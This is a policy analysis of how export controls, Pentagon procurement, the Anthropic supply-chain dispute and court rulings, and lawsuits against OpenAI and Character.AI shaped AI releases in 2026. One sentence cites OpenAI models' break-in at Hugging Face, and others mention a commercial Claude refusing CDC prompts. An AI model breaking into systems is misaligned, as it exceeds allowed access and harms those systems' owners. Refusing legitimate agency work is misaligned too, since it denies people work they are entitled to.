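Chinese companies can also rent chips that they cannot buy. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that on 16 November the bureau restricted chip sales to overseas data centres that might serve these companies. The rule also requires new licences for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sees a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion. Companies with sales under way have 90 days to get the licences. Johnson adds that Nvidia made $12 billion of deals with Megaspeed, and that some of those chips may have ended up in China. Tang (2026), in *AI chip export restrictions target China's access to U.S. technology*, says the aim is to limit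 China's ability to train its best models on American chips.

According to Bessent, Nvidia's H200 is still the most advanced chip that China can buy under licence, and China has ordered few of them while it tries to build its own. If that is right, it weakens the case that the two countries are in a sprint, because a country that cared only about the next few months would buy the best chips it could. China may be accepting slower progress now in exchange for a supply that Washington cannot cut off, which makes sense in a long competition with no definite end.

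Export controls on chips leave American AI developers free to work, and may even leave more chips for them. But the order that Anthropic received on 12 June 2026 restricted an American developer's own models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's foreign employees, could access its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic had released Fable widely that week. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) reports that the company could not check its users' nationality at scale, so it had to shut the models down for everyone. Lawfare describes the order as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

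The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable was back online the next day (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman (2026), in *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, connect the closer oversight of new models to fears that military intelligence services in China, Russia and elsewhere could misuse them. The government does not publish letters of this kind, as Just Security points out, so other developers could not read the order to learn what might lead the government to send them one.

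An executive order of June 2026 also set up voluntary government access to new models up to 30 days before release, and explicitly rejected mandatory licensing. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that the order to Anthropic amounted to the licensing that the president had ruled out. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under government pressure, it would first offer GPT-5.6 only to users the government had vetted. By October the administration had still not published the framework for early access, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, notes that outsiders do not know, among other things, which models it covers.

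These measures mostly delay access to a finished model, not the training of the next one, although a ban on foreign employees could slow research too. They also fit the idea of a race better than a safety pause would, since the government was trying to keep a capability away from its rivals. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that they could backfire by slowing American innovation and helping Chinese companies win customers abroad. That risk is higher where open-weight Chinese models are good substitutes. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) notes that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, so the US government cannot withdraw a Chinese model by sending a letter to an American company. Still, in the summer of 2026 the US government showed that it will accept a delay of several weeks to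 a leading American model when it judges the security risk high enough.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump and Xi discussed AI at two meetings in the autumn of 2026. In September they agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). China's account of those talks, summarised in Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026), mentions continuing a dialogue on AI and jointly preventing its misuse.

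Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the new chip rule. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety. Trump also said that they had agreed on the need for some joint guardrails, but gave no details.

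Bessent made the most specific claim the next day, when he said in a television interview that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He insisted that this had "nothing to do with competition", and also argued that American labs must keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. These views are compatible, since a rule about who authorises an attack does not limit how capable the AI may be.

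China's published account is vaguer and does not mention military AI or guardrails. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi said the two countries should guard against AI's security risks and keep it "always" under human control. It also reports that Trump wanted more cooperation on "super intelligence", his administration's name for AI, and that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. Voice of America found no mention of the military agreement in any written statement released after the talks, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

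Without a text, even the agreement's scope is uncertain. Bessent first described it as requiring human involvement in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then as banning AI from acting autonomously in "major military actions". A drone that chose and destroyed a single truck on its own would break the first version, but perhaps not the second.

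## How military demand shapes what AI companies build and deploy

The US government restricted access to Anthropic's models in June 2026, but governments can also influence AI developers as customers. Armed forces can pay for software, admit a company to classified work, negotiate what its software may do, and threaten to exclude it if it refuses their terms.

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024. The Pentagon vetted the company for 18 months before clearing it for Top Secret projects, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic also built Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. Its terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations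 and the analysis of foreign intelligence. Safeguards in the commercial version of Claude can sometimes intervene when they detect harmful use, but Claude Gov only records a risk score, which Anthropic cannot see.

Anthropic had therefore loosened its restrictions for the military before any public dispute. But the military also put the company through security checks that few other customers would demand, so military demand does not always make AI companies less cautious.

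### The Pentagon's case for speed

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how reliably an AI system does what people intend.

The strategy turns this view into rules for buying AI. Hegseth wanted the newest models in service within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for choosing suppliers. He gave officials 180 days to write "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. A board that meets monthly can waive any requirement not set by statute, and his list of possible "blockers" includes testing and certification. He also required modular systems so that the Pentagon can swap components at commercial speed, which makes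 it easier to replace a supplier as well as a model.

Hegseth's first premise is that speed decides military competition, and some wartime uses of AI support him. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who leads the Air Force's special operations command, told Congress that AI "bots" had converted top secret intelligence to a lower classification within seconds during the Iran war so that troops could share it with drone operators. But Admiral Frank Bradley, head of US Special Operations Command, warned that troops "have to be very careful" about using AI to deliver lethal force. He can imagine AI choosing targets if people are confident it will "deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered". AP's *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026) also quotes Helen Toner of Georgetown University, who points out that commanders need to avoid friendly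 fire and civilian casualties for their missions to succeed. If she is right, some of the caution that Hegseth treats as delay helps missions succeed.

The second premise, that delay is riskier than imperfect alignment, is true in some cases and false in others. Suppose an army at war expects a new tool to save ten of its soldiers a month. There is a 5 per cent chance that the tool has a fault that would kill 200 people, and two months of testing would find it. Testing would prevent ten deaths on average, but the delay would lead to 20, so the army should deploy the tool at once. If the chance of a fault is 20 per cent, testing would prevent 40 deaths on average, and the army should wait. In peacetime, the delay would lead to no soldiers' deaths in the short run, so even a 5 per cent chance of a fault would justify the tests. Seven weeks before the war with Iran began, Hegseth told officials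 to weigh such risks "as if we were at war", and he applied the same rule to office software and weapons.

He also assumed that the newest model is the best one to deploy. Newer models are usually more capable, but their weaknesses can be hard to predict. *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (Nichols, 2026) examines task results published by METR, in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts but failed twice on a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. Nichols favours wide military use of AI agents but wants commanders to qualify them on real mission tasks first. Commanders would have little time to do this within thirty days unless the Pentagon gets the model before its public release.

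### From office work to targeting

In December 2025, the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its staff access to commercial AI models. Nichols reports that it reached 1.5 million users in six months, about half of the three million military and civilian personnel it is meant to serve. That figure may include people who logged in only once. Special operations leaders mostly describe AI as help with administrative and routine work.

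AI also helps the military find and strike targets. AP cites a case study from Toner's centre in which the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used AI to target artillery as efficiently as the best unit in recent American history, with 2,000 fewer people. An anonymous Pentagon official told AP that the department wants tools that help troops identify, and so strike, targets sooner. A newer kind of tool uses AI agents to offer commanders new target options "within seconds" (Tucker, 2026, *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*), though concerns remain about who controls such agents.

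The largest known test of AI targeting is the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. American forces used Maven, a system from the data company Palantir that combines intelligence from many sources and helps commanders select targets. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

The US military says humans make the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The pace of the strikes alone does not disprove this. Checking 1,000 targets for half an hour each would take 500 hours, which 63 people could do in one eight-hour shift. Planners may also have checked many of the targets before the war. But a rule that a person must approve each strike does not show how carefully anyone checked the target, and the number of strikes does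 not show how many hit the right place.

### The Minab school strike

One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in the Iranian town of Minab, but AI's role in the deaths has not been established. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Palantir has an interest in saying so, but its denial is compatible with the reports of outdated intelligence. If old records listed the building as a military site, Maven could have worked as designed and still presented it as a target.

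Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek. Without them, outsiders cannot tell whether Maven proposed the target, how old the information was, who approved the attack, or what checks came before approval. If the press reports are right, imperfect alignment was not the main problem. Even a perfectly obedient system can send a missile to the wrong building when its data are old and its users are in a hurry. Hegseth left that danger out when he compared the risks.

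### Anthropic's two limits

The Pentagon and Anthropic began to argue over terms in autumn 2025, while discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked the company to drop all its usage restrictions. Anthropic dropped most of them but would not allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without human control. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

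Both limits had been in Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon from the start. They existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them or see how the military used Claude.

Pentagon officials replied that the law should set the limits, and that no supplier should have a veto over military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had suggested officials could call the company in real time to ask for an exception. The objection is serious, because a commander under missile attack may not have time for a phone call. Michael also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Press reports linked the operation to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had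 no objection to that use.

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, meaning a security threat whose use in government work is restricted, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make the company provide Claude without restrictions. He was therefore threatening to treat Anthropic as either a danger to national security or essential to it.

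Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some others. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. The war with Iran began a day later, and the military kept using Claude in it, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*.

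Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March, under two laws. It was the first such designation of an American company, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). On 4 March, Michael was still sending Amodei contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because challenges under one of the laws can go only to the federal appeals court in Washington. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the measures before her on 26 March. On 8 April the appeals court refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. It weighed financial harm to one company against judges managing the military's supply of AI during a war, as Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* recounts. The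 final rulings also went in opposite directions:

| | San Francisco, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Military procurement law, section 3252 | Supply-chain security law of 2018 |
| What counts as a risk | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
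| Chance to respond | Due before the exclusion | Could come afterwards |
| Result | Anthropic won | The Pentagon won, 2–1 |

The two courts can both be right about the definitions because the 2018 law is broader. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the appeals court had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic might have "noble intentions", but that the 2018 law depends on what a company does, not why.

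Katsas was concerned about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Lin had found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot access, change or switch off a model once it is running on military systems. The majority answered that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using models that are "trapped in amber". Hegseth's 30-day rule strengthens this argument, since a military that constantly replaces its models has to trust the developer each time. But the Pentagon and its cloud providers test every new Claude model before approving it, and Lin found nothing in the government's record to explain why that testing would be insufficient.

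If unpredictability were enough to exclude an AI supplier, the Pentagon would have to exclude all of its AI suppliers. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called AI "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The government conceded in San Francisco that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model.

Something else must have set Anthropic apart, and the rulings do conflict over what it was. The appeals court thought it was the company's refusal of a term that the Pentagon considered essential. Lin thought it was Anthropic's public criticism, because Hegseth had denounced the company's "arrogance" and Michael had complained in his memo of its hostility in the press. The government had also said in a filing that it feared secret changes to Claude whatever the contract said, and Lin took this as a concession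 that signing would not have saved the company. The timing fits both explanations, since Anthropic refused the term and published its criticism on the same day.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief for the government, defends its position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026). He accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but objects to a supplier of critical software keeping control over lawful military uses. That objection is a good reason for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, which Lin agreed it was free to do, but a weaker reason to punish the supplier's other business.

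Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented in Washington. She thought the 2018 law covered deliberate subversion, not a contractor's open enforcement of limits the government dislikes. She also warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same designation. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, so the September ruling stood. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

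### What rival companies did

OpenAI announced a deal to provide AI to the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. In a leaked memo to Anthropic's staff, Amodei dismissed the deal's safety measures as "safety theater", though he was criticising a direct competitor. The Pentagon has since promoted its work with Google, OpenAI and SpaceX. In January, it was already planning to put the Grok model on classified and unclassified networks, according to Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (2026).

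Some employees of Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity, but their employers still sold AI to the Pentagon. Several technology trade associations also filed in support of Anthropic.

If only one company sets limits on military use, it may lose the business without preventing the uses it objects to. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. A limit still has some effect if the replacement is less capable or takes months to install.

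The Pentagon may also gain by excluding a supplier it would rather keep, if doing so deters other suppliers from demanding limits on use. Suppose Claude is worth $500 million a year to the Pentagon, the best rival model is worth $450 million, and Anthropic's two limits would cost the Pentagon $20 million. Keeping Claude with the limits is then better by $30 million. But if accepting them led three other suppliers to demand limits that cost $20 million each, the Pentagon would lose another $60 million and would do better to exclude Anthropic. Lin's finding that officials wanted to make an example of the company fits this reasoning. If all the leading companies already had the same limits, the threat of exclusion would be much weaker, because the Pentagon would lose every good model by carrying it out.

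A large enough lead can also protect a company. In April 2026, after Anthropic announced its Mythos model, White House officials discussed working with the company, and news reports said that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using the model. Both agencies wanted a model unusually good at cybersecurity, and Anthropic's limits on weapons and surveillance did not deter them, but a company with an ordinary model could not count on the same treatment.

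### How much the Pentagon matters to AI companies

Military contracts are small compared with the civilian market. Anthropic's agreement was worth at most $100 million a year. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026), so a contract of that size would add 0.2 per cent. Hegseth's strategy reflects this imbalance, as he wrote that the private sector's commercial innovation was fuelling the military race and planned to draw on the hundreds of billions of dollars that investors are putting into AI. His 30-day deadline starts when a company releases a model to the public, so the military's timetable depends on civilian releases.

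The Pentagon's influence goes beyond its own purchases, because its contractors buy AI too. In its lawsuit, Anthropic estimated that the measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars" if all of them stayed in force. Even a $2 billion loss would be 20 times the most it could earn in a year from its Pentagon agreement. Lin has since struck down Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic, but the remaining designation could still drive customers away. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers advise contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely.

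The evidence that military demand rewards fewer restrictions is fairly strong. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions during negotiations and lost its place as a supplier over the two it kept. But these were restrictions on military use, and there is no sign that Anthropic changed the Claude it sells to everyone else. A government customer may want its own version because the commercial one can refuse its requests. In 2025 the commercial Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

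The evidence that military demand speeds up releases is much weaker. The 30-day rule gives companies a reason to prepare a military version alongside the civilian one, but not to release either sooner. In the same year, the government also delayed public access to models it considered dangerous. Overall, military buyers adapt civilian models more than they direct the models' development, and their influence is greatest over the terms of use.

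### Rules for autonomous weapons

New legal restrictions would narrow what "any lawful use" permits. On 21 November 2026, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to draft a text and that governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

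If the United States joined a binding treaty, the treaty's ban would apply to every supplier, and a company could refuse a forbidden use without losing the work to a rival. A nonbinding text would leave the Pentagon's contracts as they are. The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite its work on drones. According to an internal memo of 30 November, reported by DefenseScoop, the command is meant to begin operating by 1 October 2027, more than a year before the experts' deadline.

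## How lawsuits against AI companies affect what they release

People who sue an AI company can influence it even if they have never bought anything from it, whereas the Pentagon has influence because AI companies want its business. The risk of damages makes an early release more costly. An injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it, can take a product off the market. Discovery can expose a company's internal decisions. A rival can also sue to raise a competitor's costs, whether or not it expects to win.

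### The cost of releasing early

Suppose a company can release a model now or spend three more months testing it. An early release would bring in extra profit of G, but it would raise the chance of losing a lawsuit by q, and losing would cost D in damages. The company does better to wait if

q × D > G.

Only the increase in the chance of losing matters, because someone might sue and win even after the tests.

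As a hypothetical example, take three companies for which an early release raises the chance of losing by 10 percentage points. The court would award $200 million against any of them. In millions of dollars:

| | Profit from early release | Most it could pay | Average cost of early release | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large company | 100 | 200 | 20 | Release early |
| Small company with assets of $300 million | 5 | 200 | 20 | Wait |
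| Small company with assets of $30 million | 5 | 30 | 3 | Release early |

The award deters the richer of the two small companies but not the large one, which has more customers and so earns more from three extra months of sales. It doesn't deter the poorer small company either, because that company has only $30 million to lose. If it loses the case, it goes bankrupt and the claimants collect at most 15 cents of each dollar. Economists call such a company judgment-proof. An award of $2 billion would persuade the large company to wait but would make no difference to the poorer small one.

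In the example, all three companies face the same award, but a company with 20 times as many users will probably harm more people. If it also faced 20 times the damages, it would wait, just as the richer small company does. Legal fees don't grow this way, since a lawsuit over one death costs about as much to defend whether the chatbot has a million users or a billion.

### Families and states against OpenAI

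In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had talked to ChatGPT about suicide, sued OpenAI over his death. By 1 December 2026, there were 33 coordinated suits against the company in San Francisco, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* explains that it is still unclear whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible for such deaths.

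In June 2026, Florida became the first US state to sue OpenAI, and eight more states followed on 14 October. They accuse the company of breaking consumer protection laws by presenting ChatGPT as safe while it gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people to hurt themselves or others. OpenAI replied that it had already built protections for children and wanted policies that "apply to the entire AI industry — not just one company" (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

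Florida wants civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, as well as damages and the return of profits, according to PPC Land (2026). If a court found 20,000 violations, the penalties could reach $200 million. OpenAI takes in that much in a day and a half at its recent annualised revenue of about $50 billion. The total could be far larger if the court counted every harmful conversation as a separate violation.

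OpenAI has changed ChatGPT for young people since the suits began. It announced parental controls about a week after the Raines sued and launched them within the month, which suggests that the suit at least sped up their release. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stricter safeguards, in August 2026. Florida had sued two months earlier, but the other eight states sued two months later, so those eight suits can't have caused the change unless OpenAI expected them.

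Lawsuits may well have led AI companies to add safeguards to their chatbots. When Kentucky brought the first state action against an AI chatbot, early in 2026, some other companies began changing their policies to prepare for possible investigations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026). Counting only the changes that follow a company's own lawsuit would miss this effect. But a company might also add parental controls because parents want them or because a regulator has asked questions, and OpenAI faced both pressures. All these changes added safeguards to products already on sale, and there is no public sign that the suits delayed a new model.

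OpenAI could still avoid much of this liability. In a suit over a mass shooting at Florida State University, it argues that the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech protects it. The widow of one victim disputes this, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. If courts accept the defence, q in the formula will fall close to zero for claims about what a chatbot told someone, however large the possible damages.

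### Asking a court to stop development

An injunction can constrain a rich company more than damages do, because the company can treat damages as a cost of doing business but cannot pay to ignore a court order. On 28 September 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked for a temporary injunction against OpenAI. Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* reports that the injunction would stop the company from developing models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors. The motion relies partly on incidents that OpenAI had disclosed, including its models' break-in at Hugging Face (Walker and Lotz (2026), in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*).

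Nobody appears to have reported a ruling on the motion by early December. In September, a federal judge had sent the case back to Florida state court (Dickerson 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*), so a state judge would have to decide whether a consumer protection law can apply to the training of models outside Florida. Applying it that way would be a much bigger step than ordering changes to a product sold in the state.

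OpenAI's September pause in training had begun eight days before Uthmeier filed his motion, so the motion did not cause it.

Courts have issued narrower orders. In April 2026 a woman asked a California court to keep her ex-boyfriend off ChatGPT because she feared he would use it to plan violence against her. The judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account locked until a further hearing in May and to give her lawyers his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. OpenAI says it had suspended the account the day before she sued. If so, the order stopped the company from restoring the account but required nothing new of it except handing over the logs.

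### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI, a service where people talk to AI characters, made a larger change than OpenAI. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old, died by suicide after a sexual and romantic relationship with one of the characters, and his mother sued in October 2024. A year later the company announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters, the main use of the service. Regulators and journalists were also pressing the company, so the lawsuits were probably one cause among several.

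In January 2026 Character.AI and its co-defendant Google settled several of the families' suits. Google had hired Character.AI's founders and licensed its technology. When a company cannot pay damages, one option for claimants is to sue a richer partner.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. It had more than $50 million of debt and blamed high development costs, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. The lawsuits may have contributed through legal fees, settlements and the loss of young users, but the company did not mention them in its explanation, and nobody can tell how much they mattered without seeing its accounts. The bankruptcy therefore does not prove that liability destroys AI start-ups.

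Character.AI's bankruptcy shows what happens to claims against the company. It asked to sell its assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances" (*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026)). In such a sale, the buyer gets the business without its old debts, and people with claims against the company share the sale money with its other creditors. Smirks and Pangs won the platform at an auction in early December with a bid worth more than $32 million. Disney bid $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and for certain legal claims that belong to Character.AI (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026)). Only $24.7 million of the Smirks and Pangs bid is cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026).

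Together the bids are worth a little over $52 million, which may not cover the debt. The full debt could be well above $50 million, and the costs of the bankruptcy come out of the proceeds first. The service will keep running under its new owner, who will be liable for any harm it causes from then on. The prospect of a sale like this weakens deterrence, because a company's managers know that the product can stay in use even if the company's debts are not fully paid.

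State attorneys general also used the bankruptcy to press for changes. Forty-two of them, who say that 2.1 million of the 21 million American accounts belong to minors, tried to block the sale of users' chats (Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*). Character.AI now says it will not transfer the accounts or data of users under 18. The objection is a likely reason, since the court must approve the sale. The hearing is scheduled for 7 and 8 December (Faisal (2026), in *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*).

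### Copyright and training data

The copyright suit *Bartz v. Anthropic* led to the largest known payment by an AI company to people who sued it over training data. Three authors sued in 2024 because Anthropic had trained Claude on their books. Judge William Alsup ruled in 2025 that the training was legal but that Anthropic had wrongfully taken millions of books from pirate websites. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of some 482,000 books. Authors or publishers had claimed 91 per cent of the books by the time another judge gave final approval in July 2026 (Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026)). She rejected arguments that the sum was too small, according to Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026).

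The way US law sets copyright damages helps explain why Anthropic settled. A court can award at least $750 for each infringed work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was deliberate. For 482,000 books, the total would be between $362 million and $72 billion. Even a 3 per cent chance of the maximum award would have had a higher expected cost than the settlement.

Anthropic began changing where it got its books before anyone sued. According to Alsup's ruling, the company became less keen on pirated copies for legal reasons, and in February 2024 it hired a former head of partnerships for Google's book-scanning project to find another source. It then bought and scanned millions of printed books. The threat of liability therefore seems to have changed how Anthropic acquired books more than the lawsuit did, although the company kept the pirated files until the settlement required it to destroy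 them.

A company that reads Alsup's ruling will conclude that it should buy its books, since a used copy costs a few dollars and Anthropic paid $3,000 per pirated book in its settlement. The ruling gives the company no reason to train fewer models or to release them later. It also doesn't bind other courts, and no appeals court reviewed it because the case settled.

Other claimants have done less well. In 2025 a different judge in San Francisco ruled for Meta in a similar case because the writers who sued had not shown that its AI harmed the market for their books, though he suggested that others with better evidence might win. In September 2026 an appeals court upheld the dismissal of a suit by programmers who accused OpenAI and Microsoft of taking their code. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit*, the court held that the programmers had not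 made clear early enough that they objected to their code being used as an input to AI. Dozens of copyright cases remain, so the price of training data could still rise.

### Suits between rivals

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and now runs a competitor, xAI, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman over the company's shift away from its original non-profit mission. In May 2026 a jury rejected his $150 billion claim (Tabios (2026), *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). A claim that large is a burden even if it looks weak. If OpenAI had put its chance of losing at 1 per cent, the expected cost would have been $1.5 billion, as much as Anthropic paid to authors.

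There is little sign that the burden of Musk's lawsuit slowed OpenAI's releases. The company launched GPT-5.4 in March 2026 and GPT-5.5 in April, shortly before the verdict. In May 2025, while the case was pending, it dropped a plan to end its non-profit's control of the business, but it attributed that decision to talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The attorneys general had more direct power over the plan than Musk did, though his lawsuit helped to draw attention to it.

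xAI also accused OpenAI of stealing its trade secrets through engineers who changed jobs. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case on 15 June because xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced one of them, Xuechen Li, to take secrets (The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026)). She did not allow xAI to amend its complaint again, according to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*. A victory for xAI could have made labs more nervous about hiring from each other, which is one of the ways that methods spread. The dismissal leaves hiring as it was, except that a careful lab will tell recruits to leave their old employer's files behind.

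Both suits would have given OpenAI legal bills and distracted its managers, whatever the motive. A weak case does not prove that a rival sued only to cause trouble, since xAI may have believed its accusation.

### What the suits revealed about racing

Musk's lawsuit revealed the most to outsiders. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had to read entries from his diary to the jury, including one in which he asked, "Financially what will take me to $1B?" Former board members and executives testified about Altman's honesty. Florida then used the diary, the testimony and a deposition from the case in its own lawsuit.

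This evidence is more about money and trust than speed. The most serious claim about racing is in the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026), which alleges that OpenAI learned early in 2024 that Google planned to release a new model that spring. OpenAI allegedly moved the launch of GPT-4o up to the day before Google's release and tested the model for one week instead of the months it needed. The complaint also alleges that Altman personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time, and it quotes an employee as saying, "We basically failed at the process."

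If Florida's allegation is true, it is the clearest known example of a frontier lab cutting its tests to beat a particular rival. But Florida cites no source for the claim that Google's plans caused the change of date, and the employee's words come from press reports in 2024, not from discovery. OpenAI said at the time that it had not cut corners, though it admitted the launch had been stressful for its teams. If the case reaches discovery, Florida can ask for the original launch date, the test plan and any messages about changing them, which would come close to settling whether the allegation is true.

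Fear of discovery may also make companies keep worse records. A safety researcher who writes "we need two more months" creates evidence for a future claimant if the company releases the model anyway. Managers might respond by giving the researcher the two months, or by asking staff to raise such concerns only in person. A legal duty to record safety tests would make the second response harder.

### More careful companies or richer incumbents?

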